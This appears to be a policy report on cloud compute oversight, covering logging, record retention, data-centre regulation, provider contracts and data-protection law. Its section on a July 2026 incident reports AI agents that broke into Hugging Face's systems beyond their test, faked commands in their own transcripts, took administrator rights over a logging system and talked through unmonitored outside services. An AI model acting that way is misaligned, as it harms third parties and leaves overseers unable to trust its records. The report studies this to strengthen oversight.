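CloudTrail already offers much of this as an option. Every hour it produces a signed list of hashes for the new log files, linked to the previous list. This lets a customer detect tampering by an intruder. But Amazon holds the signing key, so an outside deposit would still be necessary if the log were used as evidence about Amazon's own conduct.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the log includes every event. Numbering the entries exposes deletions, and a regular "nothing to report" entry shows that the logging software was still running. To detect a false entry, an investigator needs a record from someone else. For example, readings from a landlord's electricity meter could show that a hall of servers was running when the cloud provider claimed it was idle.

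### How much data this produces

Resource use takes up far more space than the other records. Consider a run on 20,000 chips that lasts 90 days, with one 100-byte sample from each chip every ten seconds:

90 days × 86,400 seconds ÷ 10 = 777,600 samples per chip

777,600 × 20,000 chips × 100 bytes ≈ 1.6 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 terabytes

At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $31 a month, or $2,600 over seven years. The training run would cost about $86 million at $2 per chip-hour, so even storing ten copies in ten places would add a trivial amount.

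Samples every ten seconds are enough to estimate how much computation a customer used, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs readings every second, which would take up about 16 terabytes for the whole run. The provider could keep those readings for a few weeks, run the classifier on them and log the result. If it kept only the ten-second samples, nobody could run the classifier later. A 100-byte daily total for each chip would take up 180 megabytes over the run, which is small enough to keep for many years.

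### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was not a training run, but it is a rare public example of investigators trying to reconstruct what happened on many machines. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The same month, the testing organisation METR published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

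METR had two main sources, both from OpenAI's systems. One was a copy of the improvised message board on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. To test for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. From this, it estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

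The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Many transcripts were also incomplete, partly because resetting an agent's software environment wiped its recent history. The copy of the board did not cover some agents' communication through outside services.

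The agents had also interfered with the records. METR estimates that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked commands, where the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because the entries were already false when they were recorded. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had deposited hashes of the board elsewhere each day, METR could have checked whether earlier posts had been altered.

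OpenAI could not link its investigation to Hugging Face's using only its own records. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from a storage account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the culprit by comparing records that neither could have obtained from its own systems.

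Logging did not lead to a quick response. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June about related activity in an earlier test. Staff traced the activity to the agents and found the message board in use at the time, but the team on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI now plans to apply the same minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, covering account permissions, network activity and administrative commands.

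A cloud provider could have supplied only some of the missing evidence. Its logs would normally record machine starts, the amount of data leaving the machines and administrative commands, all with exact times. The agents' messages and reasoning, which showed METR why they attacked, are customer content. Provider logs can therefore corroborate a developer's account of an incident, but investigators would still need the developer's records to explain it.

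### How long to keep records

OpenAI's earliest known file written by an agent to the shared system in 2026 dates from 20 April. The alert that started the main investigation came on 19 July, exactly 90 days later. If logs had been kept for only 90 days, the earliest entries would have been expiring just as investigators began to need them.

Ordinary security breaches often take longer to find. Mondaq cites a 2025 IBM survey in which British organisations without automated security tools took an average of 168 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. A regulator may also start investigating a training run late, perhaps only after the finished model has caused harm.

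It would make sense to count the retention period from the end of a run and vary it by type of record: a few weeks for per-second readings, a year or two for ten-second samples, and several years for daily totals, administrative actions and customer identity. SB 1047's seven years would fit the last group. Heim and colleagues note that some governments already require communications companies to retain information on customers' activities for a set time, which is a precedent for a legal minimum. For records about named people, however, data-protection law favours shorter retention.

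### What operators must report today

The UK's main proposed reform is Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It would make data centres an essential service under existing cybersecurity regulations if their rated IT load (the maximum electrical power available to the computers) is at least 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner's business. At 700 watts per H100, 1 megawatt could power at most about 1,400 chips, so the lower threshold would cover any rented site large enough for a frontier run.

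Under the higher threshold of 10 megawatts, a developer could run about 14,000 H100s for its own use, counting only the chips' own power. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in around 20 days. If the rest of the equipment doubled the power needed per chip, the developer could run half as many chips and would take about 40 days.

The bill as introduced named the communications regulator Ofcom and the Secretary of State as joint regulators. The government later proposed Ofcom alone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Operators would have to give Ofcom their name, address and contact details within three months of designation, according to the UK government's *Data centres* factsheet. The factsheet does not list chip numbers, customers or training runs among the initial categories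 of information, but the government could add categories through secondary legislation.

Operators would also have to report incidents that have, or could have had, a significant impact, including near misses such as an intruder who reaches the cooling controls but does no damage. According to Mondaq, they would send a first report to Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and warn affected customers as soon as reasonably practicable. The existing regulations, which cover cloud providers, allow 72 hours and require no notice to customers, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* factsheet. A cloud company that runs its own data centres might have to report the same incident both as a cloud provider and as a data-centre operator, and Microsoft has asked for an exclusion.

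In the EU, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 already applies to cloud and data-centre companies, generally those of medium size or larger. These companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A 2024 implementing regulation lists what they should log where appropriate, including administrators' activities, the use of system resources and physical access to buildings. These logs would cover much of what an investigator of a training run would want. The companies must protect the logs from unauthorised changes, but can choose how long to keep them.

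Singapore passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It requires major data centres of at least 10 megawatts and large cloud services to hold security and resilience licences, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. Amendments to another law extend cyber-incident reporting to most major data centres, as The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports.

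Malaysia's planned disclosures of chip imports and electricity use come closest to a register of computing capacity. The only chips operators would have to declare are those under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government also wants to know each site's location and operator, and expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo said in November that no mechanism requires data centres to report incidents, even flood damage, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). He is considering such a requirement.

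| | Who reports | What they report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if only for the owner's use | Contact details, serious incidents and near misses | Before Parliament in October; needs secondary legislation |
| EU NIS2 | Cloud and data-centre companies, generally from medium size | Significant incidents | In force through national laws |
| Singapore | Most major data centres | Cyber incidents | Passed in October |
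| Malaysia | Data centres with chips under US export controls | Chip numbers and electricity use | Planned |

Under the incident rules, a frontier training run that goes smoothly is not reportable, however large, but theft of the model from the data centre probably would be. Malaysia's disclosures would show where large numbers of chips are, but electricity figures would be a weak check on those disclosures. Tom's Hardware points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power. A site using 7 megawatts for its chips could have 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s at full power, or more of either chip running at lower power. The article concludes that reliable checks would need physical audits or a way to track individual chips.

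### How a regulator might get access

With routine reporting, providers send a regulator a standard summary at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The summary might have one line for each very large customer, giving its code, its chip-hours and the most chips it used at one time. Only this arrangement would reveal a training run split among several providers. However, the regulator would collect sensitive business information about many innocent companies, and a leak would expose all of it at once.

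Disclosure on request leaves the records with the provider until the regulator has a reason to see them. The UK bill would work this way for anything beyond registration and incidents. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff and enter premises. According to Mondaq, the maximum penalty for failing to comply with an information notice would be £10 million. Disclosure on request exposes much less data, but the regulator has to know whom to ask, and has to ask before the provider deletes the records. It needs a quick way to order a provider to preserve records while it prepares a full request.

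METR's work shows another difficulty with requests: the company chooses what to hand over. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 from a broader search, and METR revised its report significantly. OpenAI cooperated willingly, but it set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgement calls. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies, and could use a numbered log with deposited hashes to check whether the company had left anything out.

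Access to more records does not guarantee a better understanding of them. Many of the transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, and expects that it missed some of the agents' errors. A regulator that received every provider's raw logs would face the same problem continuously, which is a good reason to limit routine reports to totals.

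Escrow is a compromise in which the provider encrypts its detailed logs and deposits them with an independent body that cannot read them. The provider splits the key into three parts, for itself, the regulator and a court, and any two parts can open the deposit. The regulator therefore cannot read the logs alone, and the provider cannot delete them or block access if the regulator and the court agree to open them. However, a provider could deposit incomplete or meaningless data without anyone noticing for years, so the court would have to open random samples from time to time. The measures above would not require any operator in the UK, Singapore or Malaysia to put its logs in escrow.

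These models could be combined. Providers would report totals for the few customers near a legal threshold, deposit a daily hash of everything else, and release details on request. Full escrow might be worth the trouble only where the provider is also the developer, or where the regulator has reason to expect records to disappear.

Sharing records between countries is harder. Malaysia's minister has offered to tell American officials which facilities hold particular chips, but his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China when the US rule took effect. In October the British government proposed limiting international sharing under its bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Confidentiality agreements are another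 obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most Malaysian operators have them with their clients.

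## What do existing cloud and data-centre contracts already allow?

Confidentiality agreements are one of several contracts that determine what a compute provider may ask, record, disclose and switch off. A cloud customer usually accepts several documents together: a customer agreement with the general terms, an acceptable-use policy that lists banned uses, data-processing terms that cover security and personal data, and a service level agreement. The service level agreement sets reliability targets and gives the customer service credits, which are discounts on its bill, if the provider misses them.

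These documents sometimes conflict, and companies differ on which one prevails. Microsoft's data-processing terms override the rest of its agreement, so Microsoft could not use a broad power elsewhere in the agreement to escape a privacy promise in those terms. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer agreement overrides the use policy, but the terms for particular services override the customer agreement.

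### Standard terms at AWS and Microsoft

The table compares the AWS (2026) customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, with Microsoft's standard terms. The Microsoft column draws mainly on *For Online Services*, as it stood in August 2026, and on a March 2019 subscription agreement that was still on Microsoft's website in September 2026.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must disclose | A working email address and means of payment; a declaration that neither it nor its owners are on a sanctions list | Records of the products it uses, if Microsoft checks its compliance |
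| What the provider may monitor | Metered use, for billing | Metered use; on Microsoft's AI services, automated classifiers may look for violations |
| Access to customer content | Only to run the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order | Disclosure only if the customer authorises it or the law requires it |
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, harm to AWS or other customers, possible liability, possible fraud, serious breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Breach of the terms, unpaid bills, protection of customer data |
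| Notice | AWS may suspend as soon as it gives notice | Notice first, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once; 30 days for unpaid bills |
| Extent | Any part of the services, or all of them | The minimum necessary part, for as long as the reason lasts |
| Government orders | AWS may end the contract at once to comply with the law or a government request | Using the service in breach of a government order violates the use policy |
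| Limit on liability | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Service credits | None during a suspension | The only remedy if a service misses its reliability targets |

Google Cloud says it looks for problems such as compromised passwords and keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing. It normally warns a customer before suspending a project, but may suspend without warning if a violation creates an "emergency security issue". It answers most appeals within two business days.

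CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, has a broader policy on paper. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lists banned uses but expressly says the list is incomplete, and the company reserves the right to act against unlisted uses.

Colocation agreements, under which a landlord rents out space and power, usually cover the building rather than the computing done in it. The tenant typically names the people who may enter, pays for metered electricity and keeps its equipment within the power limit. The landlord can usually disconnect a tenant that does not pay or equipment that endangers the site, and it gives the tenant credits for power failures. It has little reason to promise not to read content, since it has no login to the tenant's servers. It has no obvious right to ask what the tenant is training.

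### The four duties under these clauses

The standard terms require very little customer checking. Under AWS's terms, customers declare that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is subject to sanctions, but this is only the customer's word. A provider can ask for much more before it accepts an order for thousands of chips, because it can refuse the order. It would probably need new contract terms to question an existing customer about its owners or training plans.

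Providers can add such wording quickly. AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website. Microsoft generally applies new terms when a customer renews or buys another subscription. Microsoft (2026) described a June change to its use policy as an update "for clarity", but *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, identifies three entirely new prohibitions in it.

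Cloud providers can already detect large runs from billing records. AWS's promise about customer content does not stop it from adding up a customer's chip-hours. It is less clear whether providers can use chip telemetry, because neither AWS's nor Microsoft's general terms expressly allow the company to use such readings to work out what a customer is doing. Microsoft's right to run classifiers applies to its AI services, which probably don't include renting chips to train one's own model. An express clause on telemetry would remove this uncertainty.

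The June update also gave Microsoft the right to slow service to a customer that exceeds any usage limit in its documentation. Heim and colleagues proposed slowing a workload while a provider resolves questions about it. Microsoft could perhaps do that by adding a limit to its documentation on how many chips customers can use if they have not declared their training plans. But the clause looks designed for ordinary overuse, and a customer with a reserved cluster would probably object that it had already paid for the capacity.

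Providers can keep their own logs without asking the customer, although AWS's agreement sets no minimum retention period. Microsoft's customer agreement also gives it a limited right to see the customer's records. On 30 days' notice, Microsoft can check compliance with its terms, using an independent auditor if it wishes. The right covers only those terms, so an auditor could not use it to examine the safety of a training run unless the agreement contained safety terms.

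Governments already obtain some provider records through legal demands. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 demands concerning business and other institutional customers and had to provide information in 94 cases. In 49 of these, it disclosed only data such as subscriber details and internet addresses. In the other 45, it had to disclose content, but none of it was Azure content belonging to a commercial, public-sector or educational customer. Authorities therefore appear able to obtain identity and login records without new contract terms.

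Existing contracts allow emergency interruption in some cases. AWS may suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to a third party, which would cover agents that were attacking another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. This ground fits less well when a training run has attacked nobody but might produce a dangerous model. To suspend that run, AWS would have to argue that continuing it could expose someone to liability.

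Microsoft's policy has a similar gap. It bans illegal use, violations of others' rights and unauthorised access to computers. It also restricts uses in which a failure of the cloud service could cause death or serious injury, but this does not address the danger a training run may pose when the service works properly. Neither company's general terms list the size of a training run as a reason for suspension.

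AWS's contract expressly allows it to terminate a customer immediately to comply with a government "request", which need not be binding. The clause on temporary suspension does not mention such requests, so AWS would need another ground to suspend the customer instead.

Termination could also destroy data that an investigator or the developer needs. AWS normally leaves a former customer's content in place for 30 days, but it makes no such promise when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Microsoft may delete a customer's data if the customer does not fix the problem within 60 days of being suspended. Both companies' contracts would need a clause requiring them to preserve checkpoints and records after an emergency stop.

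A duty would conflict with existing promises mainly if it required a provider to read customer content. Microsoft promises to share customer data only with the customer's permission or when the law requires it, and AWS makes a similar promise. A statute could override these promises, but a voluntary safety programme could not. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces a CoreWeave clause under which the company has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the customer's data for information subject to particular legal requirements, though CoreWeave could still count that customer's chip-hours.

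### Who pays for a mistaken stop

Suppose a developer rents 38,000 H100s from AWS, and AWS wrongly suspends the developer for ten days. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the rent is about $1.8 million a day, or $18 million for the ten days. AWS may bill the developer for charges during the suspension and owes no service credits. If AWS reasonably believed it had grounds to suspend, it probably has not broken the contract.

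Even if the suspension was a breach, the standard terms exclude liability for lost profits and for losses from the service being unavailable, and cap liability for other losses at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the developer was halfway through a 90-day run and had rented nothing before, that cap would be about $82 million. For customers in the EU, AWS accepts that the limits do not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

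These terms should make a provider fairly willing to act in an emergency, because the customer bears most of the loss if the provider makes a mistake. They also give the provider little financial reason to investigate carefully first, although losing a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars would matter much more than issuing service credits.

### What filings reveal about negotiated contracts

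Large developers usually negotiate their contracts for frontier clusters rather than accept standard online terms, and most of these contracts are private. The spending commitments in Anthropic's prospectus show roughly how much money is involved, but not when a provider such as Amazon may suspend the service.

CoreWeave has filed some contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One redacted agreement, whose file name suggests that the customer is Meta, has exhibits specific to that customer. They set out security standards, data-protection terms, a use policy, a maintenance-notice policy and service-level objectives. A second filing, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, defines the use policy as the version attached to the contract.

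That wording suggests that CoreWeave could not post a stricter policy on its website and apply it to this customer. The two companies would have to amend their agreement, or a law would have to override it. Providers therefore have the least freedom to change terms on their own for the customers most likely to train frontier models. Legislators would have to impose new duties by statute, or providers would have to wait and negotiate them as contracts come up for renewal.

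### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025, Microsoft cut off part of its service to a unit of the Israeli military, a rare public case of a large cloud provider doing this to a powerful customer. The case concerned surveillance, not AI training, but Microsoft had to decide without opening the customer's files whether the customer had broken its terms.

In May 2025, after an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) initially reported finding no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

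On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit was Unit 8200, which conducts signals intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Leaked documents reportedly referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

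Nine days later, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the interim result to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the review used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that nobody opened the ministry's content.

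The records, which included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, supported parts of The Guardian's account. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but continued other work for the ministry. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

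Microsoft relied on its standard terms of service, which it said prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. It said its Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for AI services bound the ministry. The use policy in the February 2025 version of Microsoft's *For Online Services* did not mention mass surveillance, but it banned unlawful use and violating the rights of others. Microsoft was therefore probably applying that general language, the AI code, or both. A provider might interpret general language just as broadly to cover a dangerous training run, but the customer would have stronger grounds to dispute this than if the contract named the banned activity.

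The inquiry formally ended in June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*), and its findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. The Decoder criticised the inquiry for not establishing what the military had stored or how it had used the data.

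The case shows that a provider can act on business records without reading content, but it is weaker evidence that a provider can discover a violation that way. Microsoft's earlier review had found nothing. The later one began with specific allegations from people outside the company, which the records helped Microsoft check. Smith wrote that these sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

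Business records should be more informative about a frontier training run than about stored data. Chip-hours limit how much computation a customer could have done, whereas nobody can tell from a storage bill whether the customer stored recorded phone calls or weather data. Business records still do not show whether the model is dangerous, so a whistleblower or the developer's own staff may have to supply that part of the evidence.

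The process was also slow for an emergency. Fifty days passed between The Guardian's article and Smith's announcement, more than half the length of a 90-day training run. The Decoder reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country during that time and, according to sources, planned to transfer it to AWS.

Local staff may not tell headquarters everything, either. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about the ministry's use of its systems. A provider with a duty to report large training runs would need a reporting route that does not depend on the sales team that handles the customer.

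### How duties travel down a chain of contracts

AWS has contracts with its customers but usually not with the people who use those customers' services. It therefore makes customers responsible for these end users and requires them to suspend any end user they learn has broken the terms. Lawyers use the term "flow-down clause" for a requirement that each company passes on to the next.

Law Insider's *Common use of Amazon Web Services Clause in Contracts* includes a clause that lets a reseller change its terms to match changes in the cloud provider's terms, with both taking effect at the same time. A large provider could therefore introduce a customer check that soon applied to customers two or three contracts away.

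A flow-down clause can require a reseller to check its customers without requiring it to tell the cloud provider who they are. To find out, the provider would need a separate right to see the reseller's records, and the reseller would need its customers' permission to share them.

NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia, the chip manufacturer at the top of the supply chain, would stop selling AI chips to buyers that rented more than 50 percent of their graphics processors to Chinese firms. Nvidia apparently intended to include the limit in future contracts. It also warned buyers about the legal risk from the pending Remote Access Security Act.

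Nvidia's limit is a proportion, while the new export rule requires a licence above an absolute amount of computing power. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese firms and stay within Nvidia's limit, even though the export rule applies at 750 chips, about one sixty-fifth of that number. A small company that rented 600 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese firms would break Nvidia's limit but stay below the licence threshold. Nvidia's limit therefore can't replace the licence requirement, although it may stop someone from building a data centre mainly for restricted customers.

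Nvidia can enforce the limit by refusing the next order, but it must rely on the buyer's figures unless its contracts let it inspect the buyer's records.

### Can a cloud with broad suspension rights be reliable?

Customers object that it is unsafe to run anything important with a provider that has wide powers to suspend them. A mistaken suspension can stop a business, and the customer may be unable to fix the alleged problem because it has lost access. In April 2026, a customer posting on Google's security forum as vince5959 (2026) reported in *Urgent* that Google had suspended a project because of a hijacked account, and that the customer could not get in to cancel the stolen keys. This is a single unverified complaint, but the problem is plausible.

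Two business days for an appeal might be tolerable for a small website, but would cost a developer renting 38,000 H100s about $3.6 million in rent for idle chips.

Customers may also respond by leaving. The Decoder, citing Globes, reported that Israeli defence units had moved large parts of their cloud systems from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Those two companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel that would keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. If only one provider adopts strict emergency terms, the developers who most need oversight may choose its competitors.

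Providers can answer that their customers already accept very broad powers. AWS, for instance, may end its standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. That is a fair point about small customers, who have no choice, but a developer committing billions of dollars can insist on something better. A narrow emergency clause could actually make its position more secure than the standard terms do. The clause might provide that:

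1. A customer that wants more than a stated number of chips must give its legal name, its ultimate owners, the purpose of the work and the expected number of operations. It must update these details if they change.
2. The provider may record chip-hours, power, network volume and chip utilisation, and may use them to estimate the size and type of a workload. It will not open customer content for this purpose.
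3. The provider will keep those records for a stated period and give them to a named authority on a lawful demand. It will tell the customer about the demand unless the law forbids this.
4. The provider may suspend a workload only if a competent authority orders it, or if two senior officers record reasonable grounds to believe that the workload threatens imminent serious harm.
5. The provider will ask the customer to stop the workload first, unless the delay would increase the danger. It will suspend only the machines it needs to.
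6. The provider will preserve checkpoints, logs and other customer content for at least 90 days, even if it ends the contract.
7. The provider will give its reasons within four hours, and an independent reviewer will hear the customer within 24. The suspension will end after 72 hours unless the reviewer or an authority extends it.
8. The customer will pay no rent for suspended machines. If the reviewer finds that the provider had no reasonable grounds, the customer will also receive a credit for the time it needed to restart.
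9. Any reseller must put equivalent terms in its own contracts.

Some of these terms are already normal practice. The limit on how much a provider may suspend resembles Microsoft's "minimum necessary part", and Microsoft credits prepaid fees if it ends a service in a country for regulatory reasons. The numbers are illustrative, and the parties could negotiate them.

The fifth item matters because the developer can end a single job, whereas the provider may have to withdraw the whole cluster.

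Waiving the rent on 38,000 chips during a 72-hour suspension would cost the provider about $5.5 million, which might make it hesitate when it should act. Charging the customer anyway, as AWS's terms allow, removes that hesitation, but then the provider loses little by suspending carelessly. A workable compromise seems to be for the provider to waive the rent when it chooses to suspend, and to give further credits only if its decision was unreasonable. If a public authority orders the suspension, legislation should settle who bears the loss.

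## Do these duties fit with data-protection and privacy law?

A contract can allow a provider to record and share information about its customer. But some of that information describes people who never signed the contract, such as the customer's owners and administrators, and data-protection law gives them their own rights. The EU's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept a close copy after leaving the EU. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but a 1986 statute and the Constitution limit what the government can learn from a provider.

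### Which records are personal data

The GDPR covers information about identified or identifiable living people, not companies, so the fact that a developer rented 38,000 chips for 90 days is not normally personal data. The GDPR therefore does not cover most of what a provider needs to estimate the size of a training run, but it does cover many related records.

| Record | Personal data? |
|---|---|
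| A company's chip-hours, power draw or network volume | Usually not |
| The same figures for a sole trader or one researcher's account | Yes |
| Names and contact details of owners, directors and staff | Yes |
| An administrator's commands and the time of each | Yes |
| IP addresses used to log in | Usually, because the provider can link them to a person |
| Customer content | Often, since training text contains names and private details |

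If a provider replaces names in its logs with codes such as "administrator 12" but keeps the list of names, the log entries are still personal data for the provider. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. A regulator that can order the provider to hand over the list probably has such means, but an independent custodian without that power may not.

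### The provider's two roles

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A cloud provider is usually a processor for customer content, because the developer decides what to train on. It is a controller for account details, billing records and login logs, which it collects for its own purposes.

The proposed duties mostly concern the second group. A provider that opened customer content to look for a dangerous model would be pursuing its own purpose, so it would become a controller for that inspection. It would then need its own justification for reading data about people it has no connection with. A processor may depart from the customer's instructions if EU or member-state law requires it to, but not if only American law does.

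A data-centre landlord is a controller for its entry-badge records and camera footage. It is normally neither a controller nor a processor for the data on its tenants' servers, which it cannot access.

### Testing each duty

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs at least one of six legal bases, and two are most relevant here. One is a legal obligation under EU or national law. The other is "legitimate interests", for which the controller must show that the use is necessary and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. UK law has both, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of recognised interests, including national security and emergencies, for which the controller need not weigh the use against those people's interests.

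Customer checks involve more personal data than the other duties. A provider could probably rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis to screen the directors of a company ordering thousands of chips. It would struggle to justify demanding identity documents from everyone with a free trial account, because the GDPR allows it to collect only the data its purpose requires, and a free trial doesn't provide enough compute to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim's compute threshold therefore fits the GDPR better than the 2024 US draft, which set no threshold for identifying customers.

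Providers may also find it hard to trace a company's owners. In 2022, the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, so a provider may have to show a legitimate interest before it can consult one. A provider could search directors' criminal records only if a law specifically authorised it.

Customer checks by cloud providers can be compatible with privacy law. European banks carry out more intrusive checks under the GDPR, because money-laundering law requires them to. Goemans and colleagues, citing the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, report that checks by cloud providers have been "deemed incompatible" with other rules, such as those on privacy, but that is too broad as a general claim. The objection is stronger when no comparable law requires the checks, or when the provider is following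 a foreign government's scheme.

Detection raises fewer problems, because a provider can add up a company's chip-hours without knowing which employee started a run. If it searched login records, collected for security, to identify that employee, it would need to justify the search, because the GDPR restricts reusing personal data for a new purpose.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping personal data in logs, but the controller must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A provider can keep a company's daily chip totals indefinitely, but it needs a good reason to keep an administrator's commands for seven years. It could record the commands under codes instead of names and delete the list linking the two before it deletes the commands, although investigators might then be unable to find a witness.

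Courts can strike down even a statutory retention period. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive, which made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for between six months and two years. A duty to keep records on the administrators of a few dozen frontier customers would be much narrower.

An emergency stop raises data-protection questions mainly when the provider preserves what is on the machines. When a contract ends, a processor must delete or return the customer's personal data unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. A checkpoint can contain personal details that the model has memorised, so a clause preserving checkpoints after an emergency stop should state that the customer instructs the provider to keep them. The GDPR's protection against some fully automated decisions applies only to individuals, so a company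 cannot use it to contest a suspension triggered by a classifier.

Providers would also need a statute to keep every report secret, as American banks must. People can normally ask a company what it holds about them, so a provider could not promise this secrecy unless the law restricted that right.

### Demands from a foreign government

If the US government orders an American cloud company to report on customers of its Irish subsidiary, the order does not create a "legal obligation" for the subsidiary under the GDPR, because only EU or member-state law can do that. Under Article 48, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though the GDPR's transfer rules may provide another ground for disclosure. Those rules might cover a single urgent disclosure, but they are poorly suited to routine reports.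 The UK's version of the GDPR has no Article 48, but its general transfer rules still apply.

An EU statute requiring the same report to a European regulator would avoid most of these difficulties. It would supply the legal basis and define the purpose, and the data would not need to leave the EU. The statute would still have to be necessary and proportionate, or the Court of Justice could annul it.

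The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives some protection to non-personal data such as chip-hours. Cloud providers must take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if disclosure would conflict with EU or national law, including trade-secret law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific. That system must also let a court review objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. The provider must then hand over as little data as it can and normally tell the customer first. A standing demand for reports on every large customer would probably not be specific enough.

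In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected this kind of friction when the Commerce Department proposed its customer checks. They compared the proposal to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which helps American authorities obtain data that American companies store abroad and which caused a backlash in France. They also thought European privacy campaigners might use the checks to challenge data transfers to the United States in general.

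The November 2026 export rule raises a similar problem, because a Swedish data centre may have to tell its chip supplier whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country owns or controls any of its customers. If the answer is no, the data centre could say so for all its customers in one statement, without naming any individual, provided BIS and the supplier accept this.

### The ban on general monitoring

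The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The act gives cloud computing as an example of the hosting services it covers. However, it defines hosting as storing a customer's information, and it is debatable whether that includes renting out bare machines for computation.

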